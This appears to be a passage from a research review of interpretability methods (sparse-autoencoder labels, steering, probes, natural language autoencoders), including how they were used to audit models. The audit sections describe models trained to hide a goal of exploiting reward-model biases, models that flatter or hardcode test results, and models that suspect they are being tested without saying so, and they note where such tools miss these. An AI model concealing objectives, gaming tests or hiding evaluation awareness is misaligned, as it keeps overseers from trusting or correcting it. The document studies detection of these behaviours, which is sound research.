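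These results don't establish how many Neuronpedia labels are wrong. The selected latents steered better than random ones even under their original Neuronpedia labels, so part of the gain came from picking good latents. Popular tags are also easy concepts, and prompting scored higher with them too. Jørgensen and Hansen used the best few dozen pairs per forum from SAEs with 131,000 latents, so their results are weak evidence about a typical latent. They also couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the public Llama Scope SAEs.

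The judge also scored some outputs too low. A latent labelled "training" made the model draw a house out of the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth, but the judge gave the drawing zero for the concept.

### Describing both ends of a latent

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) introduced DAFI, an agent that writes three descriptions of each latent, covering what activates it, what it promotes, and how the two are connected. DAFI steers the latent at its most active token in texts where it already fires, which is closer to how the latent normally operates than steering it in a neutral prompt. DAFI then checks the descriptions against the results and revises them for up to ten rounds.

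Liu and colleagues compared what a latent fires on with what it promotes, using 215 latents in Gemma 2 2B that had reliable descriptions of both. The two descriptions expressed the same concept for only 29.3% of the latents. For 63.7%, the concepts were different but related. For example, one latent fires on tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai". The remaining 7% had no clear connection, as with a latent that fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

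So 70.7% of the latents had ends that were not equivalent, but that does not make all of their labels misleading. Turning "tourism" into the names of resorts helps a model predict the next word, and someone who searched for tourism would probably be happy with that latent. The categories are also fuzzy. Two researchers who independently sorted 40 latents agreed on 70% of them.

DAFI used about 758,000 tokens per latent, compared with under 5,000 for TokenChange, so it is more practical for testing a shortlist than a whole library. When Liu and colleagues used it to choose latents for AxBench concepts in Gemma 2 2B, it beat the output-score filter by 30.5% and no filter by 23.2%, averaged over different numbers of retained latents. By those figures, the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter. Arad and colleagues used a larger model, a different judge and different instructions,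 and Liu and colleagues say their own result doesn't disprove the earlier one.

### Latents that steer better than the labelled one

SAELogits' *Results* page describes a method that picks latents by the tokens they promote. It uses a language model to check whether the tokens fit the concept, and favors latents that promote their top tokens strongly. For example, one latent for joy promotes forms of "appreciate" with an average score of 18, and another promotes forms of "celebrate" with an average score of 100. Steering with the weaker latent produced broken sentences before any joy appeared, while steering with the stronger one produced a coherent story about a celebration.

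SAELogits' steering set included the latent that the label came from for only 31 of AxBench's 500 concepts (6.2%). The method still scored 0.351 at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, compared with AxBench's 0.140 for the labelled latents. This is a good reason to test other candidates before steering with the top search result. The labels of the excluded latents aren't necessarily false, since a latent can do what its label says and still be left out in favour of one that does it more strongly. The score is hard to interpret because Arad and colleagues got 0.387 at the same layer with the labelled latents and no selection.

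A library with better label scores is only slightly more likely to steer well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and measured each one's SAEBench label score and AxBench steering score. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.298, so if you pick two of the SAEs at random, the one with the better label score also steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among the least sparse.

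This compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the better-labelled of two latents in one library will steer better. Wang and colleagues also selected latents by how much steering changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328. The output-score filter reached 0.233, so in this study it did work on the 2B model. They tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which inflates the result.

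After this selection, label scores no longer correlated with the improvement (−0.07). Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the gap between interpretability and steering widens among the most effective latents, but the evidence is weak because they measured improvement as a percentage of each SAE's starting score, which favours SAEs that started low.

### What a failed steering test shows

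If editing a latent labelled "sarcasm" doesn't make a model sarcastic, that shows only that the edit failed at this strength and on these prompts. The latent may still detect sarcasm very well. It may also need a different strength, or act through attention.

Ablation tests can also miss a latent's effect when other latents carry the same information. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that switching off a single latent rarely changed a behaviour the researchers knew it was tied to, probably for this reason. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found three latents that could substitute for one another. Suppressing any one of them had little effect, but suppressing all three reduced the model's answers on unrelated tasks to placeholder text.

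Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recommend testing each latent at several strengths, alone and with related latents, and comparing it with a random direction of the same size. They steered two models with latents whose top examples were an AI's disclaimers about itself. The output switched to a contemplative voice in Qwen3 1.7B and to a collective "we" in Gemma 2 2B. A test at only one strength could have confirmed or refuted the label, depending on the strength.

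A failed test is stronger evidence against the label if the same procedure works on a similar latent with a known effect, and if the test has also failed at several steering strengths and on related latents. It is then reasonable to reject the label as a description of the latent's effect on the output, though the label may still correctly describe the inputs that activate it.

### What a successful one shows

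A successful steering test is also easy to overrate. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) retested a published latent in Gemma 2 2B that fires on names the model doesn't know. They confirmed that strong steering with the latent makes the model decline to answer questions, but the effect appeared only beyond the values the latent takes on ordinary text. Steering within that range barely changed how often the model declined.

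Their alternative is to copy values between matched inputs. Take a question about a known film, where the model answers, and one about an unknown film, where it declines. Installation gives the latent its "unknown" value while the model reads the question about the known film, and removal does the reverse. Che and Li divide each change by the natural difference between the two kinds of question:

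$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\text{change after installing the value}}{\text{natural difference}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{\text{change after removing it}}{\text{natural difference}} .$$

In a hypothetical case, a model declines to answer 80% of questions about unknown films and 10% of questions about known ones. If installing the latent raises the 10% to 17%, the latent accounts for 7 of the 70 percentage points, or a tenth of the difference. A high value for installation means the latent is enough to produce the behaviour, and a high value for removal means the model relies on it. A low value for removal is less conclusive, because other latents may carry the same information.

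The real latent for unknown names transferred only a small fraction of the difference. The method did give a positive result for a set of 147 latents in the small model Pythia-70M, which earlier work had linked to matching verbs with singular or plural subjects. These latents scored high on both sufficiency and use with nouns that the earlier work hadn't included.

Steering with the Eiffel Tower latent worked best at nearly twice the latent's recorded maximum activation. The experiment showed that the latent can control the output, but it did not establish whether Llama uses the latent when it writes about the tower without steering. A searcher can get closer to an answer by first trying strengths below the maximum on the dashboard, then switching the latent off in texts where it activates without steering.

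## What such searches have shown about models, compared with other methods

Auditors have used feature libraries to answer questions about whole models, such as whether a model has a hidden goal or why it gave a strange answer. In several of these audits, they also tried other methods on the same question, and SAEs often did worse.

### A model with a hidden objective

In the best-known exercise, in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude to hide an objective and had four teams that didn't know the objective look for it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found it.

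Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the model's training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The model first read invented documents about a paper, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal why. An auditor who notices the chocolate has found only a symptom, and to win must establish that the model knows it is exploiting documented errors in reward models.

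Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes at this task relied crucially on access to the training data, which makes it hard to isolate what the SAE contributed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, replaced the human teams with an agent, a language model that works through a task with tools. With chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, the agent succeeded in 13% of runs, and pooling many runs raised this to 42%. Agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same documents as the model but failed with one trained without the invented documents, so the first SAE may only have given them an indirect way to search the documents.

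Searching the documents directly worked very well when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limited agents to the early training texts. The agents often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, apparently because they mostly searched that data.

The same team then trained an SAE only on generic text, and it didn't reliably help agents with any combination of tools. In their reports, the agents cited latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself. Agents with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences, could succeed without any training data. Noqta (2026) gives their success rate as 12% to 15%, compared with under 3% for the baselines.

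Anthropic has also released a replication based on Llama 3.3 70B. Simple black-box methods, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, failed to uncover its objective. An existing Llama latent related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited the biases. But Anthropic did not run an auditing game with this model, and a relevant latent is much easier to recognise when you already know the objective.

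### What later audits found

AuditBench extends the exercise to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 chats with each model, usually using one extra tool, and submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model checks whether any guess is right.

For the SAE tool, Sheshadri and colleagues ran 50 general questions through the model, took the 50 most active latents at each token, and kept only the tokens where the latents shared a theme. Chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs, and SAEs added little for any type of model. The best tool, in which a helper model writes many varied texts for the target to continue, succeeded in 58.0%.

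SAEs did help with one of the models that had learned to criticise proposed AI regulation. The agent discovered this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with SAE latents about AI governance and criticism of government. However, it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

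In another case, the SAE returned a latent about input and output formats in competitive programming. That was a good clue, because the model was cheating on programming tests by hardcoding the expected results. But the agent didn't turn the label into the right hypothesis. It asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly weak auditor by current standards, so a stronger one might get more out of the same labels.

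*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such tools help explain ordinary mistakes. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a function with parameters named "max" and "min" and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the error once in 30. In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Claude could request the 15 most active latents, with their labels, at up to 32 positions per call.

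The SAE did not improve on reading the conversation alone, and neither did activation oracles or a natural language autoencoder. The result held with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' output usually included both the cue and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. The researchers did not let the predictor steer or ablate latents, since that would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The test is therefore evidence against treating labels as causes, but it does not show how useful interventions on the same latents would be.

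Anthropic's own audits use latents more narrowly. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE latents among its practical tools for investigating behaviour. In one investigation, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. A natural language autoencoder's output suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each latent contributes to an output. An "ends with 91" latent, active on the original problem, contributed more to the answer than an "ends in 92" latent active on the calculator's result.

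OpenAI explains why attribution can be a better way to choose latents than a large difference in activation. If one model misbehaves and a similar one doesn't, the latents that differ most between them need not cause the misbehaviour. Attribution estimates the effect of changing latent $i$ by $\Delta z_i$ on some output $y$ as

$$\Delta y \approx \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_i}\,\Delta z_i .$$

If one latent differs by 50 and has a slope of 0.001, its estimated effect is 0.05. If another differs by 2 and has a slope of 0.2, its estimated effect is 0.4, which is eight times as large. These estimates are approximate, and the actual effect of a large change can be quite different.

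According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, Anthropic used gradient attribution on Claude Mythos Preview to find latents with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". As in AuditBench and the prompt-edit test, researchers started from what the model did and read the labels afterwards. None of the three involved typing in a concept to find its latent.

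### Discovering concepts or acting on known ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs may be worse than simpler methods at acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. "Unknown" here means that the researcher can't say beforehand which concept will answer the question. For example, a researcher who knows what surprise is may not know that it predicts clicks on a headline.

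They cite detection and steering, where the researcher names the concept first, as evidence against SAEs, and two other tasks as evidence in favour. In one, researchers trained an SAE on embeddings of texts such as news headlines, picked the latents that best predicted an outcome such as reader engagement, and labelled only those. This produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and human raters found them more helpful. In the other, researchers studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A "rabbit" latent was active at the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second. Interventions confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme.

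Peng and colleagues also point out that an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery than in detection. If a latent's label leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, the researcher can mark which headlines mention protests and test the idea without the latent. When the latent is used as a detector, there is no such check, so its mistakes remain in the result.

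By this argument, searching by description is a weaker use of a library, because the searcher supplies the concept. A library is more promising for someone who starts with puzzling data and reads the labels of the latents that stand out.

The main challenge to SAE-based searches is that language models can discover concepts too. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of models using their answers to 1,000 real user prompts. One pipeline had a language model describe the differences and then grouped the descriptions. The other ran the answers through a separate model and compared how often that model's SAE latents fired on each set of answers. The two pipelines proposed differences that were about equally accurate on 500 new prompts.

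The SAE's hypotheses were usually more literal. Both methods found that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, but the SAE's hypothesis described them as more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the language model found that a retrained Qwen model gave far shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Neither method found that a retrained Gemma model assumed its users were female, because the assumption hardly showed in the answers. The SAE was run on the answers and not on Gemma's own activations, so this failure isn't evidence against methods that examine a model's internals.

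Jiang and colleagues had found a clearer advantage for SAEs. When they compared one model with several others, SAE latents gave valid hypotheses more often than language models did, though in other comparisons the two methods did about equally well. Kempf and colleagues tested only pairs, so the two results are compatible. The AuditBench results are harder to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' argument, because SAEs added little even though finding an unknown behaviour is a discovery task. Peng and colleagues' distinction explains why SAEs do worse than other methods at detection, but it doesn't guarantee that they will do better at discovery.

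### How SAEs compare with probes

Probes on raw activations are generally more accurate than SAE-based probes at detecting a known concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared them on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, with up to 1,024 training examples each. For each task, the researchers chose the most promising type of probe from a standard set. When they added SAE-based probes to the set, they chose an SAE-based probe for 14 tasks, and overall performance fell slightly.

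They also tested the probes on scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data, where using only a few meaningful latents might have prevented overfitting. According to Peng and colleagues, the SAE probes didn't outperform the others there either. They attribute this to the SAE losing some of the information in the original activation when it reconstructs it.

An SAE-based probe requires the same labelled examples as an ordinary probe. Searching for a feature by its description requires none, but the searcher then doesn't know how accurate the feature is. Measuring that requires labelled texts, and once the searcher has them, training an ordinary probe takes little extra work.

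Some users accept lower accuracy in return for a readable result. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) describe a monitor they built at Barclays that predicts, before each step an AI agent takes, whether the agent needs a tool and how risky its next tool call is. They say a probe on raw activations predicts better, but they keep the SAE version because an auditor can see which latents triggered an alarm. That benefit depends on the labels, which a language model wrote from each latent's strongest examples. They also switched latents off to see whether the monitor's prediction changed. They acknowledge that this shows what the monitor relies on but doesn't establish what the agent relies on.

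Probes are also less likely to reveal something unexpected, because a probe for toxic language returns only a score for toxic language. A list of the best latents for the same task in Gemma included one about art and design, which a single score would not have shown.

### How natural language autoencoders work

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in sentences, so there is no library to search. It has two parts, both starting as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a text of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only that text and produces a new activation $\hat h$. Training rewards the pair for making $\hat h$ close to $h$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained,

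$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable English. The two parts could end up using a private code, and in some early runs the text did become garbled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on summaries that Claude wrote of the text before each activation. That gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French lowers the FVE only slightly, which is good evidence against a private code.

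Researchers repeated the couplet experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. The NLA's description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They replaced the rabbit words with mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The second line then often ended in "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time.

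The most convincing case involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language well before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a native speaker. The researchers suspected bad training data and later found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language. A search for "Russian" might have found a relevant latent, but only if someone had thought to look at the text before the answer.

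NLAs may also detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each answer and flagged the answer if any description mentioned being evaluated. They flagged more than 5% of answers on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the share of flagged answers.

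The comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the percentages themselves. Each answer has 50 chances to be flagged, so if each description had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 5% of answers would be wrongly flagged. The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. It also missed suspicion that the model had stated openly in a blackmail test, because the sample seldom included the relevant words.

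Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs can reveal what a model can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better reading NLA descriptions than reading the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen did with the descriptions. Asking a stronger model is therefore an easier way to learn a fact about the text, and the NLA is more useful for finding out what Qwen itself had detected.

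### Why the descriptions contain false claims

NLA descriptions often include details that are plainly false, a problem known as confabulation. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often true than claims about specific details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. They could check only claims about the text, and false claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch.

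Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training objective allows a description to succeed even if it misdescribes what the activation does, as long as it contains enough information to recover the activation.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which a stand-in for the reconstructor matched a true description to its activation, from among 40 activations, 95.0% of the time. After the researchers made one claim in each description false, it still succeeded 94.9% of the time. The false claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for a description of a different activation.

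The effect is small because the false claim moves the reconstruction almost at right angles to the existing error. In a simplified example, if the error has length 10 and the edit adds 1 at a right angle, the new error is $\sqrt{101}$, or about 10.05. Because the increase is so small, training creates little pressure to remove the mistake.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final training stage in which a language model rewards true statements about the text and penalises false ones. Using these rewards and penalties throughout training made the descriptions vague. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead model the whole range of activations that would fit a description, and train the verbalizer to write descriptions under which the real activation is likely. This slowed the growth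 of confabulation. More training of the usual kind isn't a reliable fix, because Bazzani and Mossing found that results on every test improved early on, but some later got worse while reconstruction was still improving.

NLAs also take far more compute to run than SAEs. They use about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation takes about 5 million tokens. The results still depend on the layer. On the model with the hidden objective, descriptions from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

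### Neuronpedia's trial of NLAs as label writers

Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the verbalizer an SAE latent's direction in place of an activation. With no further training, it sometimes wrote a reasonable label that matched the latent's top examples. They call the trial "super unscientific" and give no success rate, so it shows only that the idea is worth testing. SAEVerbalizer fine-tunes its model for this task.

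Lin and Chanin also tried three ways of scoring existing labels. The first runs the label through the reconstructor and compares the result with the latent's direction. It worked poorly, and they suspect a conceptual error. One likely problem is that the reconstructor produces whole activations, while a latent is only one part of an activation. If an activation were the sum of 50 equally strong, perpendicular directions, its cosine with any one of them would be only 0.14, even for a perfect label.

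The second method has the verbalizer describe the latent, then compares the embeddings of that description and the label. The third does the same with only the last paragraph of the description, which in these NLAs tends to be about the token itself, and it worked slightly better. Both methods measure whether two descriptions agree. A wrong label could score well if the verbalizer made the same mistake, so neither method can replace a test on new texts.

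### One question, five methods

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model thinks it is being tested. The table compares five ways to find out.

| Method | Needs | Returns | Main things it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search labels for "being evaluated" | A labelled library for that model | Candidate latents within seconds | Latents with other labels, and concepts without a latent |
| Run the conversation through an SAE | The model's activations and an SAE | The most active latents at each token, with their labels | Concepts without a latent, and how the active ones are connected |
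| Train a probe | Activations and labelled examples of tests and ordinary use | A score with a measurable error rate | Anything the auditor didn't ask about |
| Run an NLA | Activations, an NLA for that layer and a lot of computation | A few paragraphs per token, some of them false | Tokens not sampled, and information that is hard to put into words |
| Ask the model | Only the ability to chat | A direct answer | Suspicions that the model won't or can't report |
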